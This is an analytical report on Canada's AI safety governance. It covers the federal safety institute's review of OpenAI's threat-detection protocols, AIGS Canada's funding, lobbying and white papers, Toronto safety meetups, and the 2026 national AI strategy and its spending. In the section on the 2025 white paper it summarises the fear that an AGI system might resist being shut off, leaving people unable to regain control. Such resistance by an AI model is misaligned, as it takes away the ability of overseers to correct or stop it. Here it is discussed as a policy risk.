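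The institute says evaluators should withhold some details. Publishing a working method of getting around safeguards would help attackers, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. The institute suggests giving the public a general description, trusted governments more detail, and the developer the details needed to fix the problem.

### The review of OpenAI

In March 2026, after meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice, according to CKOM. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user over worrying conversations but had not told police, and the user later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

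Altman agreed to provide a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk users. He also promised a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and a way to send people in distress to local services. At Solomon's request, OpenAI would apply its new standards to conversations it had already flagged, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

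Accounts of the institute's task differ. CKOM reported that it would examine the model, while The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* described an assessment of the company's new safety protocols. Testing the model would show how ChatGPT responds to someone who talks about violence, whereas reviewing the protocols would show how the company spots such a person, who looks at the conversation, and when someone calls the police. Reviewing the protocols was closer to what had gone wrong, and by April Solomon was speaking of protocols and systems.

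Solomon said in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. He did not make clear whether this meant only written policies, or also internal records and data on how often the system made mistakes.

That data would matter. Solomon told senators that AI companies were handling 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that volume, a system that wrongly flagged one message in a million would raise 2,500 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would probably miss more dangerous people. Nobody can judge from a written policy alone how OpenAI has balanced the two.

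Solomon said the institute would report to him so that the government could decide what kind of regulation was best, and he promised to respond to its assessment. By early December 2026, no report had appeared in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's advice helped to shape the online safety bill that the government introduced in June.

Part of such a report could reasonably stay private, because a detailed account of how OpenAI detects threats could help people avoid detection, and flagged conversations contain personal information. But the institute's own advice on disclosure would still allow it to publish the questions it asked, the access it had, its general method and the limits of its conclusions. Without that information, the public has only the minister's word that the review produced the "accountability" he promised.

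### Partners abroad

Canada is a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The group now calls itself the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver, and leads its work on synthetic content with Australia. The network published a research agenda on that subject in July 2025. Canada and Australia also have a separate agreement on AI safety.

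The network lets a small institute take part in tests it could not run alone. Hemmadi reported that large AI developers have pushed for the institutes to work together because the companies do not want to submit the same model to each country separately. Melika Carroll of Cohere made a similar case for smaller firms and proposed that governments recognise one another's assessments. Canada would benefit from this only if its partners shared enough detail for Canadian experts to judge the results.

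In July 2025 the institute also signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute to support the Alignment Project, a British-led international research fund. The fund supports research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) links to a February 2026 announcement of a $1 million commitment to a global AI safety initiative, which appears to be the same contribution. The amount equals the first ten Catalyst grants combined, and few of the domestic grants address alignment.

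Britain is Canada's closest partner on AI safety. In their first agreement, in May 2024, the two governments promised to exchange staff and share computing resources. Britain's institute would also share its priority access to a national AI computing facility for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*.

Solomon renewed Canada's AI security partnership with the United Kingdom in London on October 13, 2026. The two countries agreed to work on compatible security standards and to hold regular exchanges about the abilities and risks of frontier models. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists these terms.

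The new agreement is stronger on intelligence but weaker on some practical matters. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges. In 2026 they said they were "exploring" exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and did not mention shared computing. Canada may learn more about what British testers find, but the agreement does not guarantee Canadian staff a place in those tests.

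### Access, powers and independence

When the institute opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to test models before their release. No Canadian law requires developers to allow this. Britain and the United States also began with voluntary access, and the results were mixed. Eight developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let Britain's institute check their models before launch, but the institute later had trouble getting access. OpenAI and Anthropic reached an understanding on access with the American institute in August 2024.

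The Canadian institute has an agreement on safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian company. But other developers' models raise the greatest concern about loss of control, and to examine those the institute depends on a developer's consent, a foreign partner's willingness to share, or pressure from the minister. In April 2026, it took part in talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a powerful model with restricted access.

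The institute has no regulatory authority, so it cannot compel anyone to give it information. If AIDA had passed, the institute's experts could have helped the minister interpret company records and audits. Solomon told the Senate that the government created the institute to understand the risks and "put real guardrails in place". The institute can study the risks, but putting guardrails in place requires a law or a company's consent.

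Ministers and officials have pointed to the institute when legislators asked about stronger measures. In the House, an MP asked Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, about a proposal to ban the development of superintelligence in Canada. According to openparliament.ca, Schaan replied that the institute was "very aware of the possibilities AI offers" and also mentioned the advisory group. Neither body could enforce a ban or order a developer to stop.

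Some parts of the institute are freer to publish than others. CIFAR calls its programme the institute's "independent" research engine, and university researchers normally publish their own results. The government side reports to a minister, who can decide when to release its advice, as the OpenAI review shows. ISED also promotes Canadian AI companies, including Cohere, which the institute may test. Critics of AIDA raised the same conflict of interest about its proposed commissioner. The conflict is less serious for the institute because it cannot penalise anyone, but a favourable test could still help a company sell its products.

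Defenders see the modest design as a sensible use of what Canada already has. The lawyer Carole Piovesan credited the government with building on existing strengths, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*. Bengio said the institute would help the country's researchers contribute to steering AI wisely. Régis told The Logic that policy needed "solid research" to guide it. This is a fair defence of the grant programme, because universities already employ the researchers and a new federal laboratory would have had to compete for them.

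The case for relying on the institute to oversee companies is weaker. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued that Solomon was right to summon OpenAI but should not have needed to. The centre wrote that the government would have known more about the company's practices beforehand if Canada had already created an online safety regulator with authority over chatbots. More money for the institute would not have solved that problem, because OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the institute anything before the shooting.

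## AI Governance and Safety Canada and the local groups around it

Only Parliament can require AI developers to report to a public body. According to its founder, AIGS Canada was the first civil society group in the country to lobby politicians about catastrophic risks from AI. It has done so with very little money and, for most of its history, one full-time worker.

### From a few dozen people to a national group

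Wyatt Tessari L'Allié came to AI from the climate movement, where he ran for office three times between 2010 and 2015. He moved to Ottawa in 2021 to work on AI policy. In the summer of 2022 he knew of a couple of local meetups and a few dozen people in Canada who wanted to do something about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people in the real world.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's first funding came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. *April 2023* (2023), a list of grants from the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, includes US$87,000 for him in May 2022 to "connect, expand and enable the AGI safety community in Canada". In August 2022, he announced a Slack workspace, an events calendar and a monthly newsletter.

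While looking for people to connect, he met Mario Gibney, the founder of the Toronto AI Safety Meetup, who became his co-founder. Evan Murphy, a safety researcher in Vancouver, and Briana Brownell, who ran an AI start-up in Saskatoon, joined them on an interim board. They raised a modest sum from about 50 community members and incorporated AIGS Canada on April 4, 2023.

The timing seemed good because an open letter in late March had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the new group used the press coverage to introduce itself. It hired contractors for operations and communications and placed an opinion article in the *Toronto Star*. Two large donors showed interest over the summer, but the talks produced no money. AIGS Canada ended the contracts and Gibney stepped back. Tessari L'Allié, whose own grant had run out in April, carried on without pay and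 took on personal debt.

The group's revenue was about $40,000 in 2024 and $80,000 in 2025. On September 1, 2025, it had nothing in the bank and owed a supplier $4,000. An appeal for money to finish its next white paper brought in $20,000 the next day and another $20,000 over the next few weeks, so half of the year's revenue arrived after the group had nearly closed. Partway through 2026, it had earned or been pledged $150,000.

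Tessari L'Allié says AIGS Canada has connected 1,500 people, online and at events, and that more than 700 have signed up to volunteer. Those figures measure interest better than work done. He says even the best volunteers have only a few hours a week, or are between jobs and leave when they find one. They are also spread over five time zones and work in two languages.

### Why money was scarce

The founders wanted to influence the federal government directly, which ruled out the usual donors. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from the United States, and lobbying Canadian MPs with American money would have exposed the group to accusations of foreign interference. Charities also could not fund its core political work. In mid-2025 several funders turned the group down, largely because it could apply only for funding for its apolitical work.

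AIGS Canada states on its *Who we are* page that individual Canadian donors fund it. The 2022 grant is consistent with this because it went to Tessari L'Allié before the group existed. Relying on individuals keeps AIGS Canada independent of AI companies and foreign foundations, but it also makes the group fragile. Without two new donors in 2024, the group would have lost its full-time founder.

The sums are tiny compared with what Ottawa spends on studying the same risks. AIGS Canada's 2025 revenue was smaller than one of CIFAR's Catalyst grants. Tessari L'Allié calls $150,000 a minimum of stability but too little to hire a team.

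### Papers and meetings worked better than campaigns

AIGS Canada has published three white papers, in October 2023, June 2024 and October 2025. Each briefly explains where AI may be heading and lists four or five things the federal government should do by a set date. The group also responds to government consultations. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* lists submissions on the voluntary code, the public service's AI strategy, the directive on automated decisions and the fund that helps companies pay for computing. The group also sent Parliament a brief on AIDA.

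The 2025 paper created the most opportunities for the group. It was ready just as Solomon began a 30-day consultation on the new national strategy, and by then the group could afford a part-time outreach coordinator. Hundreds of emails led to dozens of meetings with MPs, which led to six invitations to testify before committees. A video of one appearance spread widely on social media and reached the group's largest audience so far.

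Some invitations concerned subjects far from loss of control. In October 2025, Tessari L'Allié spoke to the House of Commons heritage committee about AI and the creative industries. According to AIGS Canada's *News*, he described AI's effects on artists as an early sign of what the rest of society would face.

Officials and legislators read the group's work. A former aide to a senator interested in AI has publicly described coming across it while advising the senator. But a meeting or invitation shows only that a politician was willing to listen. In mid-2026, after the group's most successful year, Tessari L'Allié wrote that superintelligence was not yet a political priority in Ottawa.

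Two attempts to reach the wider public did much worse. In 2024 AIGS Canada spent five months on a pilot for a National Conversation on AI, a series of events where Canadians would discuss the future they wanted. Universities and civil society organisations were interested, and Bengio endorsed it. The group hoped companies or unions would sponsor the events, but shelved the project when no major sponsor came forward.

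The next project was the Coalition for Responsible AI, a campaign to make AI an issue in the 2025 federal election. Polls in late 2024 pointed to a Conservative victory. AIGS Canada believed that neither Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre nor then prime minister Justin Trudeau would act on arguments alone, so it wanted voters to pressure them. It planned for an autumn election, with about ten months to prepare.

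Trudeau announced his resignation on January 6, 2025, the Liberals chose Carney on March 9, and the country voted on April 28, according to Baker McKenzie's *An election is looming* (2025). AIGS Canada launched the coalition on January 30, about three months before the vote. Donald Trump's return to the White House turned the campaign into a contest over who could best stand up to him. The call for a debate on AI that did make the news came from the consulting firm Deloitte rather than the coalition. In April, Deloitte asked the parties to take positions, mainly on public investment and adoption, as CHCH's *Experts call on parties to weigh in on AI policy* reported.

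Tessari L'Allié accepts that the coalition failed to win public attention. He blames the early election, his own workload as the only full-time staff member, and a communications firm that got little coverage, especially in English. The early election was bad luck, but a group with one employee would have struggled to run a national publicity campaign in any year. One person who knows the subject well can still write a good brief and explain it to an MP. AIGS Canada put the coalition on hold after the election, and a volunteer is now preparing to relaunch it.

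Carney's victory also changed the group's reasoning. The group judged that he cared more about arguments than about public sentiment, so a well-made plan that reached him through trusted advisers might be enough.

### The 2025 case for a global deal

In *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (2025), Tessari L'Allié notes that the leading developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say they are trying to build AGI and could succeed within one to three years. He concedes that they may be wrong, but argues that governments should act anyway because they will not get a second chance to prepare.

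He expects AGI to bring several crises at once: major accidents and attacks, conflict between states, mass job losses, a fall in income tax revenue just as more people need help, and public unrest. People might never regain control of an AGI system that caused harm and resisted being shut off. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. A timeline in the paper places AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2029, both with question marks.

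No country can protect itself alone, he argues, because one that pauses development will be at the mercy of those that continue. He describes four broad strategies that people in the field discuss:

- governments regulate the leading developers in their own territory, or buy shares and board seats in foreign ones;
- countries pool their money in one central project, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN, and share the benefits;
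- every country gets the latest models at the same time, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage;
- the first developer to build AGI safely has it police other AI systems, or people who break a global treaty.

He concludes from this that "every responsible path forward on AI requires a global deal". He thinks one is possible despite current tensions, because every government risks losing control of any AGI built on its soil and would have to deal with millions of unemployed people. Canada could bring the parties together, in his view, because it is stable, has a good reputation and strong researchers, and is unlikely to build AGI first. Carney, a former central banker, has experience with global financial crises.

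The paper recommends that the federal government do four things by the end of September 2026. The prime minister would chair a permanent task force on AGI with key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers. Canada would start global talks and host a summit by early 2026. At home, the government would build up computing capacity, cyber defences and a tax base that could survive large job losses. It would also hold nationwide consultations on whether and how to develop AGI.

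Tessari L'Allié's conclusion about a global deal depends heavily on what counts as one, and he includes everything from a statement of shared principles to worldwide enforcement of limits on development. Canada, the United States and China all signed a statement of principles at Bletchley Park in 2023, and he clearly does not think that was enough. But he leaves the question of which terms would be enough to further research, so a government that accepted his conclusion would still not know what to propose.

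Two of his strategies also seem possible without an international deal. Washington could regulate American developers, and a company might use AGI to police its rivals without anyone's permission. Tessari L'Allié could answer that neither would be responsible, since national rules don't bind foreign developers and no company has the right to police the world. That is reasonable, but it builds international agreement into the definition of "responsible", which a sceptic who prefers national regulation has no reason to accept.

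His account of why states would cooperate has a gap, too. He writes that whoever builds AGI first might gain a decisive military advantage and use it to stop everyone else, which puts states under enormous pressure to obstruct their rivals. Fear of losing control pushes governments toward a deal, but they also have reason to race because they fear coming second. He hopes the crisis will create opportunities for cooperation, but it could just as easily make rivals trust each other less.

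Canada's claim to be a "neutral broker" is weaker still. Canada belongs to NATO and the Five Eyes, and the United States buys most of its exports. Carney's decision to drop the technology tax shows how much pressure Washington can apply. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to doubt Ottawa's neutrality. Canada also has no leading AI developer, so it has little to offer in return for restraint by others.

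Canada has brokered a treaty quickly before. In October 1996 the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 did 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ban could still do a great deal of good without them, because each country that joined stopped laying mines and began to clear its own. An AGI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the leading developers work.

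The plan's schedule was its least realistic part. Tessari L'Allié warned that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place, a period that ends in April 2027. He also wrote that a worldwide pause would take cooperation, verification and enforcement on a scale "never seen before in human history". There is hardly time to negotiate such a pause if his timeline is right. The domestic half of the plan depends much less on his forecast, because better cyber defences and plans for lost tax revenue would still be useful if AGI takes longer.

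Canada did not hold a summit on AGI in early 2026, but Carney proposed an international AI body that September and created the National Council on Artificial Intelligence the following month. The council is an advisory body and only loosely resembles the paper's proposed task force of ministers, opposition leaders and premiers.

### Whether the government took the group's advice

AIGS Canada says on its website and in the 2025 paper that the government adopted the top recommendation of both earlier papers. It does not say which decisions it means, but the likely ones are easy to find.

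AIGS Canada's top recommendation in *Governing AI* (2023) was a central AI agency, set up as an expert team in the Privy Council Office. The team would follow developments, inform the country's leaders, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal departments. AIGS Canada wanted the team there because ISED and other departments lacked the mandate or the incentive to weigh all the issues.

Nine months later, at the end of July 2024, the government set up an AI Secretariat in the Privy Council Office under Mark Schaan, until then a senior official at ISED. In Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), Schaan listed its five areas of work: adoption and productivity; skills and jobs; infrastructure; safety and security; and international cooperation. AIGS Canada had asked for a similar body in the same office, but with more emphasis on watching for risks.

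Nothing public shows that the paper caused the decision. Hemmadi (2024), in *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*, attributed it to the Liberals' view of AI as an issue that involves many departments. They had already appointed deputy secretaries for two other such issues, clean growth and emergency preparedness. Anyone in Ottawa who knew of those posts could have thought of creating one for AI.

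AIGS Canada's *Governing AI* (2024), published a few weeks before the secretariat was created, made a Ministry of AI its first recommendation. The ministry would give AI its own minister in cabinet and house the regulators. Its main purpose was to take AI regulation away from ISED, which also promotes the industry.

Solomon took office on May 13, 2025. In The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for 'cabinet co-ordination' on digital files*, Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia welcomed the "bit more space" between AI and ISED. The article also noted that Solomon had no department of his own. Seven weeks later, a cabinet order assigned the Department of Industry (ISED's legal name) to support him (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister*, 2025).

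The government thus created a minister without a separate department, and left in place the conflict of interest that the recommendation was meant to remove. Schaan, who had led the team outside the industry department, returned to it. According to ISED's *Mark Schaan*, the prime minister told him in July 2025 to support Solomon directly, and by October he was associate deputy minister at ISED.

Solomon's appointment can also be explained without AIGS Canada. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Alternative Federal Budget 2026* pointed out that the Liberals had promised during the election to "supercharge" the use of AI as part of their economic plan. Solomon's first speech emphasized economic benefits over regulation, which fits that promise much better than it fits a paper about risk.

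Tessari L'Allié says few other organisations were asking for these two measures, which is some evidence in the group's favour. But others were pressing the government to lead on AI. In April 2023, six months before the first white paper, Samson (2023), of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, urged Canada to do so. CIGI later ran the workshop on AI and national security jointly with the Privy Council Office, a closer relationship than AIGS Canada has reported. To show that a white paper changed what the government did, the group would need an internal memo that cited the paper, or an official willing to confirm its influence.

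The claim also omits the other recommendations in the two papers, which made five each. Both recommended more than $500 million for governance and safety research, over ten times the Canadian AI Safety Institute's first budget. Both also recommended that Parliament improve and pass AIDA, and the 2024 paper warned that there was no time to drop the bill and reintroduce it later. Parliament let it die within seven months. Of the two measures the group counts as successes, the secretariat is a fair match on substance and the AI minister only a partial one. The timing is consistent with influence in both cases but does not prove it.

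### Local groups, and ways in

Toronto has the most developed local community. Gibney's meetup grew into Trajectory Labs, a non-profit that has run a downtown office and events space since January 2025. The space has room for about 30 people who work on AI safety, and the organisation offers mentoring and holds talks and hackathons more than once a week. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, funds it. An organisation that provides desks and talks can accept foreign money more easily than one that lobbies MPs. Foreign donors therefore help sustain the community from which AIGS Canada draws its volunteers, although AIGS Canada avoids their money.

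Newcomers need no background to attend the weekly AI Safety Thursdays. People eat and introduce themselves for half an hour, spend an hour hearing a talk and asking questions, and can stay to talk until nine, according to Trajectory Labs' *Latest Updates on AI Safety Work at Jinesis AI Lab*. They can also watch online. One event on Trajectory Labs' *Toronto AI Aligners* page, about monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, cost $5 but was free for students and job seekers.

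The groups share people as well as an audience. Kathrin Gardhouse, a lawyer who leads policy work at AIGS Canada, co-hosted a policy evening at Trajectory Labs on whether people harmed by frontier models could sue. Gibney, who runs many of the Toronto events, still advises AIGS Canada.

The community is sparser outside Toronto. Volunteers organise meetups in Montreal and Vancouver, and students run AI safety groups at several universities. For people elsewhere, AIGS Canada's Slack workspace is often the practical way to get involved. The organisation's team includes an events lead in Victoria, a volunteer manager in Edmonton and a research analyst in Moncton. Volunteers have also built a facilitated course on Canadian AI policy for people who want to understand how the federal government works before they try to influence it.

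PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, takes a more confrontational approach. It campaigns, sometimes through street protests, for an international halt to training more powerful models. AIGS Canada treats a pause as a question for the public and for international talks to settle. This position makes it easier to approach MPs of any party but gives supporters a less specific demand to campaign for.

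The Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto, reach people who would not normally go to a meetup. Geoffrey Hinton and the Global Risk Institute, a research body for the financial industry, started the series in 2024. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the first lectures, and Owain Evans, who studies unexpected behaviour in language models, gave the 2025 lectures. The speakers are working researchers, so the audience hears about experiments as well as warnings.

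Researchers with doctorates can apply for the postdoctoral places attached to CIFAR's safety grants. Brooks wrote that these places come with research support as well as money. People who want to start their own projects can apply to foreign funders. The fund that gave Tessari L'Allié his first grant is closing, but EA Funds, which ran it, is opening another for work on transformative AI, with about US$1 million to start. EA Funds accepts applications from individuals and new organisations. A Canadian who used that money to lobby the federal government would face the same suspicion of foreign interference that AIGS Canada wanted to avoid.

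Policy jobs in Canada are harder to find. AIGS Canada has more than 700 volunteer sign-ups but, for now, only one full-time paid position. Gardhouse and the group's research analyst, Suchet Mittal, have both built part of their careers at organisations that can pay. Gardhouse also works for The Future Society, a non-profit active in European AI policy, and Mittal has held a fellowship at Convergence Analysis, which studies the economic effects of advanced AI.

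## The 2026 national strategy, AI for All, and the consultation behind it

AIGS Canada published its third white paper in October 2025, the same month Solomon consulted the public on a new national AI strategy. For 30 days anyone could answer questions about the strategy online, while a 28-person task force prepared reports on the same subjects. The strategy that followed in June 2026, AI for All, promised new spending and some new laws. By December the government had made the most progress on the parts that support Canadian AI companies.

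### Thirty days of questions

The consultation asked 26 questions under eight headings, which ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reprints. Three questions on safety and trust asked how Canada could build public trust while dealing with the risks of AI, which standards and regulations would make AI products trustworthy, and who should lead public engagement. Another three were about security, and the other 20 covered research, adoption, business growth, skills and infrastructure. None of the 26 asked whether Canada should refuse to adopt or allow certain kinds of AI.

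More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, a record for ISED, and gave about 64,600 answers, or fewer than six each on average. The department did not report how many people answered the three questions on safety. Respondents chose to take part and were not representative of the country. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 per cent worked in information technology or cybersecurity. Quebec accounted for 7.6 per cent of those who gave a location, though more than a fifth of Canadians live there.

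ISED used four language models to sort the answers, one from Cohere and three from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Staff reviewed the work at several stages, and the department put the models' success rate at 90 per cent or better. At exactly 90 per cent, the models would have put about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. That many errors would hardly change the broad themes but could easily hide a minority view. The published summary includes some passages taken directly from the models' output.

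On safety, ISED reported that people wanted certification based on risk, independent audits, clear disclosure when a company uses AI, and penalties for breaking the rules. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that ISED did not report how many people wanted each. BetaKit then counted keywords in the published answers and found that ethical concerns came up about as often as economic growth (*AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*). The minister's office would not comment on how the government had weighted the responses (*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). A keyword count is also a rough measure, since people who fear regulation and people who want it both use the word "regulation".

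### What the task force advised on safety

Four members of the task force covered safety and public trust: Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere; Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student.

Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed amending consumer privacy law and bringing AI platforms under an amended version of the Online Harms Act, an earlier federal bill. Pineau suggested that Ottawa set guidelines for how developers and users evaluate and report risks, according to The Logic. Wells proposed steering federal contracts to firms that met ethics and safety criteria, and Cari Covent, a technology executive who advised on adoption, made a similar proposal. Louis Têtu of the software company Coveo called for national standards. A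 Canadian "trust label" for secure, explainable generative tools was also proposed. Only Owen's proposals would have imposed legal duties on companies regardless of whether they sought federal contracts or a label.

Members also disagreed about what the problem was. Pineau warned that Canada must "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI or lose many of its investments to a backlash, as quoted in BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. Owen's report started from harm to citizens and to the information they rely on. A government that accepts Owen's account will write rules rather than put its effort into the training and reassurance that would follow from Pineau's.

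Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that ISED's summary hid much of this disagreement. Nearly every expert agreed that people would not adopt AI without trusting it. But some wanted regulation soon, while others feared that broad rules would slow adoption, hurt Canadian firms and cover technology that Canada does not control. Geist used two AI tools to summarise the 32 reports, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the government's summary. Still, BetaKit read all of the reports and also called the result "fractured".

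### The letter and the rival consultation

Before the 30-day consultation ended, civil society groups wrote to the government to reject what it had called a "national sprint". About 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed the letter, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). They asked for a deadline of February 2, 2026, and a more representative task force. Citizen Lab (2025), a University of Toronto research group whose director signed, reported that they also wanted ISED to rewrite the survey and called the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent".

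The complaint about time was strong. Law professor Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government did not publish the task force's reports until early February, yet gave the public no extension. She argued that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The strategy came out eight months after the consultation opened, so a February deadline would probably have delayed it very little. The signatories' charge that the government had already settled its agenda is harder to test, because a government can hold firm views and still change some of them.

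The signatories held their own People's Consultation on AI from January to March 2026. It covered whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how, according to the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil society launches People's Consultation on AI today* (2026). Organisers supplied a guide for groups to hold discussions at work, at school or in their neighbourhoods and send in the results.

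The People's Consultation on AI drew 65 submissions, 12 of them from local discussions, which the organisers sent to Carney, Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, on March 30. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reported that several submissions raised job losses, and that the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory equity and human rights assessments of AI in the public sector. According to Marita's *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (2026), a participant who browsed the collection found that governance, the environment, privacy and copyright came up repeatedly. By then the open letter had 275 signatories.

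The People's Consultation was useful because it recorded the views of organisations that had stayed out of the official process, in protest or for lack of staff. It received 65 submissions, so it cannot show what Canadians in general think. The strategy cites the official consultation but does not mention this one.

### What opinion polls add

Polls are better evidence of public opinion because respondents do not volunteer out of interest in the subject. In August 2025 the polling firm Leger found that 85 per cent of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI. Regulation is a very general idea, so that majority could include both people who want to ban sexual deepfakes and people who want to halt frontier models.

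ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the full text of AI for All, gives other figures. It reports that 34 per cent of Canadians thought AI was good for society and 36 per cent thought it was harmful, while half regarded it as a threat to humanity. The last figure comes closest to the concern about loss of control, but the strategy omits the question's wording, the sample size and the date, and respondents may have been thinking of jobs or disinformation.

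The strategy also draws on an international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for training and literacy. Only 24 per cent of Canadians said they had received any AI training. ISED concluded that low literacy and low trust were holding back adoption. They may be, but the rankings cannot show that training would raise trust. People who learn more about AI might find better reasons for their doubts, and the Leger result suggests that many are waiting for rules.

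### What the strategy promises

Solomon had expected to publish the national strategy by the end of 2025. After several delays, Carney launched it on June 4, 2026, at a Toronto hospital. The strategy has six parts, which the government calls pillars.

| Pillar | New money with a stated amount | Other promises |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Canadians and democracy | $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Privacy and online safety laws; a certificate for trustworthy AI products |
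| Empowering Canadians | $50 million for creators who use AI; $30 million for children's digital skills | Free AI training for everyone; an AI agent for every post-secondary student |
| Shared prosperity | $500 million for adoption through regional agencies; $200 million for health projects | More AI in public services |
| Sovereign AI foundation | $200 million for health data | A public supercomputer; nearly 200 research chairs, up from 130 |
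| Canadian champions | $700 million for smaller firms' computing costs; $500 million for a growth fund; $130 million to turn research into companies | The federal government as a major customer |
| Global alliances | None | A technology alliance that began with Germany; support for open-source AI |

More than half of this money is for the fifth pillar, and about 2 per cent is for the safety institute.

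The main target is for 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. The 12 per cent figure comes from a Statistics Canada survey and counts firms that used AI to produce goods or services. The 2034 target covers businesses that "have adopted AI tools", which could include an office where staff draft emails with a chatbot. Nearly half of small-business owners had already experimented with generative AI, so this looser definition would make the target much easier to reach.

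The government also hopes for 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and almost $200 billion in extra economic output. ISED gives the number of jobs as "up to" 250,000 in one place and "over" 250,000 in another. It has no estimate of how many jobs AI might eliminate, so it is unclear whether the government expects employment to rise overall. The strategy promises to track the effects on the labour market.

### Adding up the money

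Published totals differ mainly because they count different things. The amounts in the table add up to $2.36 billion, which agrees with the "more than $2.3-billion" in new spending reported in *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a newspaper report reposted by CFA.

The November budget put the initial investment at $2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Two items may explain most of the difference. In his speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney promised nearly $350 million for the three national AI institutes and their research, while the strategy lists only $130 million for turning their work into companies. The government also gave $162 million to Mitacs, a non-profit that places students and researchers in companies. If the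 $350 million includes the $130 million, these items bring the total to about $2.7 billion.

A further $500 million in loans from the Business Development Bank of Canada would bring the total to $3.2 billion, but firms have to repay loans. The strategy also lists earlier commitments that don't count as new money, such as more than $2 billion for computing and $1.75 billion to encourage venture capital.

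### Rules, spending and intentions

The strategy itself does not bind AI companies. Only the privacy and online safety laws it promises could do that, and Parliament must first pass the two bills, which the government introduced in June. Spending is more certain once Parliament approves it, although a later government can cancel any money not yet spent.

Most of the other safety commitments are intentions. The government will "work on" transparency, including watermarks that identify AI-made content, and will cooperate with frontier developers on national security threats. It will renew funding for AI work at the Standards Council of Canada, but the strategy gives no amount. The planned certificate for trustworthy products resembles the trust label the task force discussed. ISED does not say what a product must do to qualify, who will test it, or whether a company can lose its certificate.

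Comparing the strategy with the consultation suggests whose advice the government took. The government used online safety and privacy law much like Owen proposed, though ministers had been interested in both subjects for years. The strategy promises high standards for the AI tools that federal departments buy, which Wells had recommended in more detail. It does not include the independent audits or strict liability for harm that some respondents wanted, and it does not require developers to test frontier models before releasing them.

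In his foreword to the strategy, Solomon wrote that Canadians had asked for a "pragmatic and prudent approach". ISED's summary shows that many had also asked for strict regulation of generative AI. AI for All responds to fears that rules will slow the economy by arguing that trust makes faster adoption possible. It is odd that the strategy contains so little regulation, since this is a good argument for it.

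One of Solomon's reasons for leaving AIDA behind, the difficulty of governing in a minority, has also weakened. BetaKit reported that by-elections and defections from other parties gave the Liberals a majority in April 2026. They could now pass a general AI law without other parties' votes in the House. The November budget still proposed no successor to AIDA.

### What the government had delivered by the November budget

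Champagne, now finance minister, presented the budget on November 5, 2026. It gave the first official account of progress since the launch.

| Promise in June | Position in November |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent of businesses using AI by 2034 | 19.2 per cent in 2026 |
| Ways to encourage people to reinvest gains from technology companies, by the 2026 budget | A tax exemption on up to $15 million in capital gains, worth $715 million over four years |
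| Equity stakes in promising AI firms | Up to $1.6 billion for Cohere; the $500 million growth fund still to come |
| Technical experts recruited into government | $17.6 million over five years |
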